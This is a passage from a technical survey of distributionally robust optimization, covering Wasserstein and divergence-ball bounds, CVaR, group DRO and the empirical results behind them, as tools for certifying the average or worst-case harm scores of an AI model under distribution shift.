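The bound also assumes that the adversary can always raise the loss at the steepest rate found anywhere. In the hypothetical log above, the steepest rate is $0.6/0.2=3$, but it is available for only a tenth of the prompts. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) calls global Lipschitz bounds "often conservative" for this sort of reason and replaces the straight line with a curve. This is the lowest concave curve that, at each distance $t$, is at least as high as the largest rise in the loss available within $t$ of any data point. Its height at $r$ is an upper limit on how much the worst case can exceed the average over the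 data. In the example, the curve climbs with slope 3 to a height of 0.6 at distance 0.2, and then with slope 0.5 to a height of 1 at distance 1.

| Radius | True worst case | Chu's bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Here the Lipschitz bound is exact at small radii, but at a radius of 0.5 it exceeds the highest possible harm score, while Chu's bound is still informative. Chu's method also works for losses with no finite Lipschitz constant, such as a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. For neural networks, Chu computes a looser version of the bound layer by layer, with rules for the attention and layer normalisation used in the transformers behind current language models. In a regression experiment, it was tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Finding a useful Lipschitz constant for a whole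 transformer is difficult.

Both bounds hold the function $\ell$ fixed, so they cover covariate shift but not a conditional shift such as the spinach outbreak.

### Losses that jump

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the worst case is useless at every positive radius. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The true distribution always produces 0, so every sample is 0 and the empirical distribution matches the true one exactly. The loss is 0 at the input 0 and 1 at every other input, so the true expected loss is 0.

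A ball of any radius $r > 0$ contains the distribution that always produces the input $r$, because moving all the probability from 0 to $r$ gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly $r$. Under that distribution the loss is always 1, so the worst case is 1 however small the radius, and drops to 0 only when the radius is zero. Collecting more data does not help, since the log was already perfect.

The developer who counts any harm score of 0.5 or more as a serious failure also has an all-or-nothing loss. If inputs vary continuously, such a loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close. But the counterexample also depends on the data lying at the edge of the failure region. If every logged prompt is at least a distance $\Delta$ from the nearest failure, moving a share $s$ of the probability to failures requires a Wasserstein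 distance of at least $s\Delta$. The worst-case failure rate is therefore at most $r/\Delta$, which is 5% when $\Delta=1$ and $r=0.05$. The distances from the data to the failures thus determine the worst-case probability of violating a chance constraint over a Wasserstein ball.

A second example from the same paper shows that the worst case can be infinite when the loss grows too quickly. If the loss is the square of the input and inputs can be any number, the adversary can move a share $r/k$ of the probability a distance $k$, which shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $r$. This adds $rk$ to the expected loss, and $k$ has no upper limit. Harm scores don't have this problem because they are at most 1.

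### How large the radius must be

A certificate needs a radius, and for sampling error Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn provide a formula. They use a theorem on how quickly an empirical distribution approaches the true one. Its assumptions are that the $N$ inputs are independent draws from the same distribution $P$ on $m$-dimensional vectors, and that $P$ has light tails, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[\exp(\lVert X\rVert^{a})\big]<\infty\quad\text{for some } a>1.$$

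Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the ball around the log contains $P$ if its radius is

$$r_N(\eta)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $m$, $a$ and the value of the expectation above. The formula holds when $N$ is at least $\ln(c_1/\eta)/c_2$, and for smaller samples the exponent is $1/a$. The case $m=2$ needs a slightly more complicated version. Whenever the ball contains $P$, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss. This holds for every decision at once, including one the developer chose by looking at the log.

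Light tails are easy to guarantee if the inputs are embeddings of bounded norm. Independence is more doubtful, because a hundred prompts sent by one person in an afternoon are not independent draws. A log with a few heavy users therefore contains less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

The exponent is what makes the formula nearly useless for text. The radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$ when $m$ exceeds 2, and here is what that factor amounts to for a million samples:

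| Dimensions | Rate factor for a million samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 768 | 0.98 |

Text embeddings often have 768 coordinates. In that many dimensions, a million samples reduce the factor by less than 2% from its value for a single sample, and halving it would take $2^{768}$ samples, a number with 232 digits. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. High-dimensional space is so large that a new input is usually far from even its nearest neighbour in the log, and probability has to move that far to turn the log's distribution into the true one.

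Choosing the points more cleverly would not help much. As Kuhn and colleagues explain in the 2019 tutorial, the theory of quantization shows that even the $N$-point distribution closest to $P$ can't approach it faster than $N^{-1/m}$. Convergence could be faster only if $P$ had special structure, for instance if real prompts occupy a thin and much lower-dimensional part of the embedding space. The formula does not use such structure.

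Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that their radius leads to over-conservative decisions, because the constants are larger than necessary and the worst-case loss over a ball that misses $P$ may still exceed the true loss. They recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap instead. This is sensible for making good decisions, but a safety case that uses such a radius loses the theorem's guarantee.

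Measuring distances between harm scores instead of prompts would give the developer a good bound for sampling error but a circular one for shift. Scores are one-dimensional, so the factor for a million samples would fall to 0.001. The loss is then the score itself, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the bound is the trial average plus $r$. Under shift, using this bound requires assuming that the scores move by no more than $r$ on average, which already implies that their average rises by no more than $r$. Distances between prompts are harder to work with, but a developer might know something about them before seeing the new scores.

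### Gao's smaller radius

The theorem above uses a larger ball than a bound on one particular loss may need. The ball is big enough to contain the true distribution, which guarantees that the worst case is at least the true value for every possible loss, however complicated. But the developer cares about only one loss or one family of losses, and for these the worst case over a much smaller ball can exceed the true value even if that ball doesn't contain the true distribution.

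Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, follows this approach and shows that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors and a remainder of order $1/N$. Earlier results of this kind held only in the limit of infinite data or for special cases such as linear models. Gao's conditions include limits on the tails of $P$ and on how quickly the loss can vary. For a single loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, one of the results says that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

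$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{N}}.$$

Here $\tau$ measures how widely $P$ spreads. If no two inputs are more than a distance $D$ apart, we can take $\tau=2D^2$. Neither the radius nor the margin depends explicitly on the dimension of the inputs. With $D=1$, $L=2$, a million samples and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0024 and the margin about 0.005.

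Gao's results add little for an assistant that the developer fixed before the trial, because Hoeffding's inequality already gave a margin of 0.0012 for a million prompts without any distance between prompts. They are more useful when the developer trains the assistant on the same log, since Hoeffding's inequality for a single loss does not cover a choice made after seeing the data. The radius then also depends on how rich the family of candidate assistants is. In the simplest version, it grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. For a network with billions of parameters and a log of a million prompts, $\sqrt{k/N}$ is far above 1. Gao's more refined analysis removes the dependence on dimension in some cases, such as linear prediction and kernel methods.

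This helps with sampling error but not with shift, because the distribution on the left of Gao's inequality is the one that produced the log. A smaller ball also covers less shift. With a radius of 0.0024, less than half a per cent of the traffic can move by a distance of 0.5.

Still, the idea of bounding the loss directly is useful for shift as well. If $P_T$ is the deployment distribution, the Lipschitz bound applies to the two true distributions just as it applies to the log:

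$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(X)]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]+L\,W(P,P_T).$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the first term on the right. With a trial average of 0.01 over a million prompts, a constant of 2 and a shift of 0.05, the deployment average is at most $0.01+0.0012+0.10$, or about 0.111, with 95% confidence. This bound avoids the curse of dimensionality.

High dimension also makes the shift hard to measure. Suppose the developer collects a second log after release and computes its Wasserstein distance from the first. In 768 dimensions, the two logs can be far apart even if the same people sent both, because two finite samples from one distribution converge to each other as slowly as each converges to that distribution. A large measured distance is therefore weak evidence of a shift, and the developer needs another basis for the 0.05 in the bound.

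### Gradient penalties

Wasserstein DRO also explains some common training methods. If the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate arbitrarily far from the data, the type-1 bound is exact, and minimising the worst case is the same as minimising the average loss plus $r$ times the Lipschitz constant. Harm scores cannot rise forever, so for them this sum is only an upper bound. The type-2 ball leads to a penalty that is easier to compute. For a loss whose gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, Gao shows that

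$$\left|\sup_{W_2(Q,\hat P_N)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)-r\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert\nabla\ell(x_i)\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}\right|\le h\,r^2.$$

A trainer who penalises the size of the loss's gradient at the data points thus approximately minimises the worst-case loss over a set of distributions. This gives a theoretical reason for a method that many practitioners already use and that requires no adversarial search.

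The approximation is good only for small radii. With an average loss of 0.01, a root-mean-square gradient of 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, the penalised loss is 0.035. If $h$ is 10, the error can be as large as 0.025, so the worst case may lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.06. At a radius of 0.2, the possible error is 0.4, four times the penalty. Chu also points out that the penalised loss alone is not an upper bound. If a harm score were flat at every logged prompt but rose steeply a short distance away, the gradient penalty would be zero. The term $hr^2$ bounds the rise that the penalty misses, so a developer who doesn't know $h$ cannot turn the approximation into a certificate.

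### Certified adversarial training

A more direct method is to run the adversary during training. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the dual but give up on choosing the radius in advance. They fix the price $\lambda$ and train the network to minimise the average of

$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)=\sup_{z}\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big],$$

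where $z_i$ is a training example and $c$ is typically the squared distance. At each step the algorithm draws an example, changes it by gradient ascent to increase the expression in brackets, and then updates the network on the changed example. In their implementation this took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

The method is distinctive because its inner search provably works when the penalty per unit of squared distance is high enough. The squared distance curves upwards, so subtracting a large multiple of it from a smooth loss leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. The penalty has to exceed the maximum rate at which the loss's gradient can change. For networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink, the inner problem is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations. A high penalty also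 keeps the adversary close to the data, so the method certifies only what they call "small to moderate" robustness.

Their certificate bounds the loss in a ball around the true distribution $P_0$, and not merely around the training data. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all networks in the family, all prices and all radii $r$ at once,

$$\sup_{W_c(P,P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

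The certificate thus covers both distribution shift and sampling error. It is tightest when the radius equals the average transport cost of the adversary's changes to the examples during training. In the experiments, changing a label had infinite transport cost, so the ball contained only distributions reachable by changing inputs while keeping their labels the same.

The term $\epsilon_n(t)$ accounts for sampling error and depends on the complexity of the whole family of networks. Sinha and colleagues admit that the resulting bounds may be too large to be practical where security is critical, and they omit the term from the plots that compare the certificate with measured performance. Without it, they can still bound the loss in a ball around a particular test set. This bound measures how sensitive the network is near those examples, but it does not extend to the population they came from.

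They tested the method on two-dimensional synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On both, the plotted certificate stayed above the worst-case test loss they could measure, and on the synthetic data it was almost tight near the radius used in training. On MNIST, every training method reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images, and theirs held up best against attacks. The condition that makes the inner search reliable held for 98% of the training images. Against large perturbations, where the theory gives no guarantee, their network did worse than some trained by heuristic methods. The certificate concerned the average loss of a small image classifier under slight changes to pixels, and a shift from software engineers to teenagers is a different and likely much larger kind of change.

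Research on this kind of training continues, for example in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025). The certificate bounds the loss used in training, but users care about errors. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss always gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error rate only if the loss is a rescaled error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not meet this condition. With cross-entropy and several other losses, a classifier with a worst-case error rate near 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one that never errs anywhere in the ball. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained image classifiers whose order appeared to reverse between the two rankings.

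The same reversal can occur with harm scores, even at a radius of zero. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a failure, an assistant that scores 0.49 on every prompt never fails. Another that scores 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a lower mean, 0.45, but fails on 90% of prompts.

Le and colleagues then design an attack that targets the error rate directly. Most earlier attacks move all of a data point's probability to a single altered input. Theirs collects several candidate inputs for each data point and divides the probability among them to raise the error rate as much as possible within the Wasserstein budget. On three standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave lower accuracies than existing attacks in most of the settings they tried. Each result is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, so the older attacks had made many of these classifiers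 look more robust than they were, and the new results may still overstate their robustness.

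## Reweighting the data: divergence balls and group methods

A Wasserstein ball needs a distance between inputs, called the ground cost, and researchers haven't agreed on one for prompts. Divergence balls don't need one because they compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same input. The worst case is therefore usually the trial log with some prompts weighted up and others down. This is far easier to compute for a language model, but most of these guarantees cover only prompts that somebody has already sent.

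### Measuring a reweighting

Let $p_i$ be the nominal probability of input $i$ and $q_i$ its probability under a new distribution $Q$. A divergence ball contains every $Q$ with

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)\le r,$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that is zero at 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $\phi(s)=s\ln s$, the chi-squared divergence uses $(s-1)^2$, and total variation uses $\tfrac12|s-1|$. Total variation is simply the share of probability that has to move, however far it goes.

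In the earlier trial, 90% of prompts were about cooking and 10% about medicine, and after release the shares were 80% and 20%. The total variation between the two distributions is 0.10, the chi-squared divergence 0.111 and the KL divergence 0.044. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 because every cooking prompt lay 0.5 away from every medical one. If the second topic were baking instead of medicine, the Wasserstein distance would presumably be smaller, while the other three values would stay the same.

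The developer who believed that at most 4 percentage points of traffic would change type was using a total variation ball of radius 0.04. For a chi-squared ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)},$$

with equality for some $Q$ in the ball as long as the weights this requires are non-negative. For harm scores with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a radius of 0.16 lets the mean double to 0.04. An assistant whose harm is concentrated in a few prompts has a high variance, so the chi-squared worst case penalises it more than one that is mildly harmful everywhere.

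### Exponential weights under a KL ball

The KL worst case follows from one identity. Pick a number $\gamma>0$ and define a tilted distribution $Q^*$ that multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential of the loss:

$$q^*_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\gamma}}{M},\qquad M=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\gamma}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives, for every $Q$ that puts no probability outside the log,

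$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\gamma\ln M-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*).$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. Every $Q$ in the ball therefore has an expected loss of at most $\gamma r+\gamma\ln M$. If we choose $\gamma$ so that $Q^*$ is on the edge of the ball, $Q^*$ attains this bound, so it is the worst-case distribution. Such a $\gamma$ exists unless the ball is large enough to contain a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst inputs. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the underlying formula to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan (1983).

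For version A in the first example, a KL radius of 0.05 gives $\gamma\approx0.284$, so each extra 0.2 of harm score roughly doubles a prompt's relative weight.

| Type of prompt | Loss under version A | Share in the trial | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 90% | 85.3% |
| Medical | 0.02 | 9% | 9.2% |
| Disguised dangerous | 0.50 | 1% | 5.5% |

The worst-case expected loss is 0.0293, compared with 0.0068 in the trial. The same calculation gives 0.0159 for the careful version B and 0.05 for version C, so DRO again picks B.

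The calculation requires a list of losses and a search over one number, $\gamma$. The developer doesn't have to find harmful rewrites of each prompt or a Lipschitz constant for a transformer. If the loss only records whether an output failed, using the KL ball amounts to setting a stricter limit on the nominal failure rate.

### CVaR as a bounded reweighting

A developer can also limit the ratio directly. Suppose no input may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was in the log. The worst case gives that maximum weight to the most harmful outputs until the probability runs out, which happens after a share $\alpha$ of the log. Its expected loss is thus the average over the worst $\alpha$ of cases, which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR):

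$$\sup_{q_i\le p_i/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\beta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound for any $\beta$, because the loss is at most $\beta+\max(\ell-\beta,0)$ and the reweighting can multiply the average of the second term by at most $1/\alpha$. The two sides are equal when $\beta$ is the loss at the cutoff for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

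CVaR limits the average loss even for groups that nobody has labelled. Suppose teenagers sent at least a tenth of the trial prompts, but the log doesn't record which ones. Keeping only their prompts reweights the log by ratios of at most 10, so their average loss cannot exceed the CVaR at 10%. For version A this limit is 0.068, ten times the overall average, because all the harm falls within the worst tenth of prompts. A group that sent only 1% of the prompts could face an average loss of 0.50.

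### Which balls contain unseen prompts

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the order of its arguments determines whether the ball can include distributions that give probability to new prompts. The divergence used above, from the new distribution $Q$ to the empirical distribution $\hat P$, is $\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/\hat p_i)$. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an input with $\hat p_i=0$. A prompt that nobody sent during the trial therefore has probability zero under every distribution in the ball, however large the radius.

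In the reverse direction, the divergence is $\sum_i \hat p_i\ln(\hat p_i/q_i)$. New prompts have $\hat p_i=0$, so they affect this sum only by taking probability away from the logged prompts. If $Q$ gives a share $\varepsilon$ to new prompts, the divergence is smallest when $Q$ multiplies every logged prompt's probability by $1-\varepsilon$, and it then equals $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. This minimum cannot exceed the radius $r$, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $1-e^{-r}$.

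| Ball of radius $r$ | Most probability on unseen prompts | At $r=0.05$ | Can it drop a logged prompt entirely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, new distribution to data | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| KL, data to new distribution | $1-e^{-r}$ | 4.9% | No |
| Chi-squared, new distribution to data | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Chi-squared, data to new distribution | $r/(1+r)$ | 4.8% | No |
| Total variation | $r$ (up to 1) | 5% | Yes |

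In the terminology Rahimian and Mehrotra describe, a ball can "pop" a scenario by giving it probability when the nominal distribution gave it none, and "suppress" one by removing all the probability it had. A developer who reads that a method uses total variation still has to check the definition because, according to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses a restricted version of that ball, which allows only reweightings of the nominal distribution.

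The unrestricted version gives a simple but coarse bound. Since harm scores lie between 0 and 1, expected harm under any distribution in the ball is at most the logged average plus $r$. With a logged average of 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, the bound is 0.06 for any assistant with that average. It must allow for maximal harm on every unseen prompt because the ball ignores similarity between prompts, so even a logged question with one comma removed counts as entirely new.

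Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make a related objection to KL balls around a finite sample. If the true distribution is continuous, the ball cannot contain it. They argue that every distribution in the ball must put positive probability on each sample point, which strictly applies to the reverse direction of the KL divergence. In the usual direction, each distribution must put all its probability on the sample points. A continuous distribution does neither, so the conclusion holds in both directions. Total variation balls have the same problem, because the distance between a continuous distribution and a finite sample is always 1, the maximum.

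One reply is that a bound can be useful even if the ball does not contain the true distribution, as with Gao's smaller Wasserstein radius. Kuhn and colleagues cite similar results for divergences. If the radius of the reverse KL ball shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the worst-case expected loss over the ball approaches the least conservative confidence bound on the true expected loss. But these results address sampling error, and the usual KL ball still excludes the unseen prompts that come with a shift.

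The other reply is to sort prompts into a few types, all of which appear in the log. The true distribution over types can then lie inside the ball, and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the standard rule for the radius. For the KL ball, the rule divides a chi-squared quantile by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of logged prompts and the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of types. With three types, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0003. The 4-point shift from ordinary to disguised requests has a KL divergence of 0.041, about 138 times the radius, so the ball does not cover it.

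### Group DRO

If the developer can name the groups that matter, there is no need for a radius. Group DRO considers every mixture of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The expected loss of a mixture is an average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts everything on the worst group:

$$\sup_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

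This gives a practical certificate for a finished assistant. Suppose the developer collects 10,000 independent prompts in each of 20 languages and finds an average harm score of at most 0.01 in every language. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each language and splitting the 5% chance of error between them gives a margin of about 0.017. With 95% confidence, average harm is then at most 0.027 under any mix of those languages. This assumes that people within each language keep asking the same things and that the harm from each answer stays the same. The bound doesn't cover a twenty-first language. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by allowing the distribution within each group to be uncertain as well.

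Training a model to do well on its worst group is harder than measuring its performance on that group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used groups to stop models from relying on misleading cues. Its Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A network can do well on average by looking at the background, but it then fails on waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training examples. The other two tasks were recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where few of the blond people were men, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

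The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates two updates. First it multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of that group's current loss and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_{h}q_{h}\,e^{\eta\,\ell_{h}}}.$$

Then it takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by the weight of the group the example came from. A high-loss group thus gains weight until the model improves on it. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Training with the method took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

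It did little by itself. Large networks can fit every training example, and a model with no training loss on average has none on the worst group either, so the two objectives agree. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent a perfect fit, either by stopping early or by penalising large parameters thousands of times more heavily than usual. These are the resulting accuracies on the worst group in the test data:

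| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, run to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary, best settings | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for each group, best settings | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
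| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

When a model can't fit all its training data, ordinary training gives up accuracy on the small groups, which is why early stopping alone made ordinary training so much worse on Waterbirds. Group DRO at its best settings lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. On the two image tasks, giving each group equal weight worked nearly as well as group DRO and is simpler. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

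Small groups also overfit more. With the heavy penalty on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. A safety team faces the same problem whenever the most dangerous kind of request is also the rarest in its data.

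Language-model developers took up group DRO early. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) traces this use from Oren and colleagues, who applied it in 2019 to make language models robust to changes of topic, to DoReMi in 2023. DoReMi runs group DRO on a small proxy model to decide how much of each domain to include in pretraining data. The 2026 paper applies group DRO to a model that learns from several teacher models, and adds corrections because noisy losses make the weights unstable. Other recent papers define the groups differently. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, and *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they mention attributes such as gender or religion.

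Most of these projects use DRO to choose what the model trains on. Theory of the training process itself is still far from covering models of that scale. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses a single neuron with arbitrary labels and leaves a comparison with the methods used in language-model pretraining to future work.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a basic problem with divergence balls in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an adversary who reweights the data can raise the error rate only by shifting weight from right answers to wrong ones. How far the error rate can rise depends only on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Unless the worst case has already reached 100%, the classifier with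 the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, so minimising either gives the same classifier.

In practice, classifiers train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, but Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the robust objective still has a solution that makes the best predictions for the training distribution. With finite data and a model that outputs a single number, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, which may be mislabelled examples.

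A divergence ball therefore doesn't help the developer rank assistants by the share of outputs that fail, because the order will be the same as in the log. The ball can still supply a bound, since the worst-case failure rate is higher than the logged one. The result doesn't apply to graded harm scores, which is why the KL ball could rank version B above version A.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately, so they let it change only the shares of known categories. They compared ordinary training, an unrestricted KL ball and this structured version, using linear models, in twelve comparisons across eight datasets and two kinds of category. The unrestricted ball had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training in all twelve. The structured version had the lowest worst-case error over category shares in eleven. On a letter-recognition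 task, it cut that error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On satellite images, it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% without lowering the worst-case error. The tests used the same set of shifts as the training, so they confirm that the method works as designed, but not that real shifts take this form.

Outliers remain a problem. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling* mentions DORO, a 2021 fix that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples before computing the worst case. In safety work, the highest harm scores may reflect the classifier's mistakes or the failures the developer is looking for, so someone would have to read those outputs before discarding them.

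### When the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why weights can have no lasting effect on large models. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Their theory covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples, including group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

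The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change how much of each input is added, but not the set of points the parameters can reach. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that set fits every example. Any method that drives the training error to zero therefore ends there, whatever weights it used on the way.

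Zhai and colleagues showed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed importance weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that the difference between the predictions of reweighted and ordinarily trained neural networks approaches zero as the networks get wider. A penalty on the parameters helps only if it is large enough to leave substantial training error. In the six-image experiment, a penalty of 0.1 changed nothing, while a penalty of 10 made the three methods' results differ.

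This fits Sagawa and colleagues' results, where group DRO worked once strong regularisation prevented a perfect fit. Defenders of DRO can also point out that Zhai and colleagues' result assumes a linear or extremely wide network trained indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions, but respond that two earlier benchmark studies of real applications found no significant improvement over ordinary training even with early stopping. To do better, they suggest more data, a better starting point from pretraining, or loss functions whose final solution does depend on the weights.

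How far this applies to language models depends on the stage of training. Sagawa and colleagues point out that generative models such as Oren's cannot reach zero loss, so a trade-off between groups persists throughout training. Repeated fine-tuning on a small set of safety examples, which a large model can memorise, is closer to the case in the theorem. The theorem does not affect reweighting the harm scores of a finished assistant, because no model is being fitted.

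### Tests on real shifts

The largest of these empirical challenges uses tables of census and traffic records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. They tried 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets. They examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of these pairs, most of the drop came from conditional shift, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics had different outcomes in the source and the target.

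The five DRO methods in the comparison used CVaR, chi-squared balls, outlier-resistant versions of both, and known groups. They were competitive in three of the seven main settings and did worse in the others, and their accuracy varied greatly with their configuration. Part of this gap may come from the underlying models, since the DRO methods used neural networks while many of their rivals used ensembles of decision trees, which suit tabular data well. But the tree ensembles lost about as much accuracy under shift as other methods, and did better on the shifted data mainly because they had started higher. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) likewise expects gains in ordinary accuracy to carry over to shifted data, but also suggests combining group DRO with better architectures.

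Information about the target distribution helped more than the choice of method. When an income model trained on California data was applied to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Adding one missing variable, whether the person spoke English well, reduced the drop to 2.1 points. This variable made no significant difference for South Dakota. DRO improved notably when Liu and colleagues used a little target data to choose its settings.

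Hongseok Namkoong, who co-wrote the study, has also developed several DRO methods. His later analysis of 10,000 DRO models, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, found that model type mattered more than the ambiguity set, whose effect was inconsistent across tasks. The worst-case distributions also looked unlike any real state. Training tree ensembles on the worst case from a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states. Namkoong argues in DRO's defence that it works when a short description captures the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups. On this view, modellers should build ambiguity sets from evidence about past shifts instead of choosing them for mathematical convenience.

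These results come from tabular data. Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift to be rarer in language, because a text usually contains most of the information needed to label it. This is more plausible for labelling a text's topic than for predicting harm. A student and a poisoner may type the same question about a toxin, but they differ in something the prompt omits, just as Californians and Puerto Ricans differed in something the census table omitted. If the log includes harmful outcomes from both kinds of user, a divergence ball can put more weight on the poisoners. But if a classifier scored the text alone, both entries have the same score, and reweighting them cannot raise it.

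## Chance constraints: limiting how often harm occurs

Most of the bounds so far limit average harm. A safety requirement is often about frequency instead, such as "no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000". Charnes and Cooper's chance constraint of 1959 expresses this directly. Let $h(\theta,x)$ be the harm score of version $\theta$ on prompt $x$, and count any score of at least $\tau$ as a failure. The developer then solves

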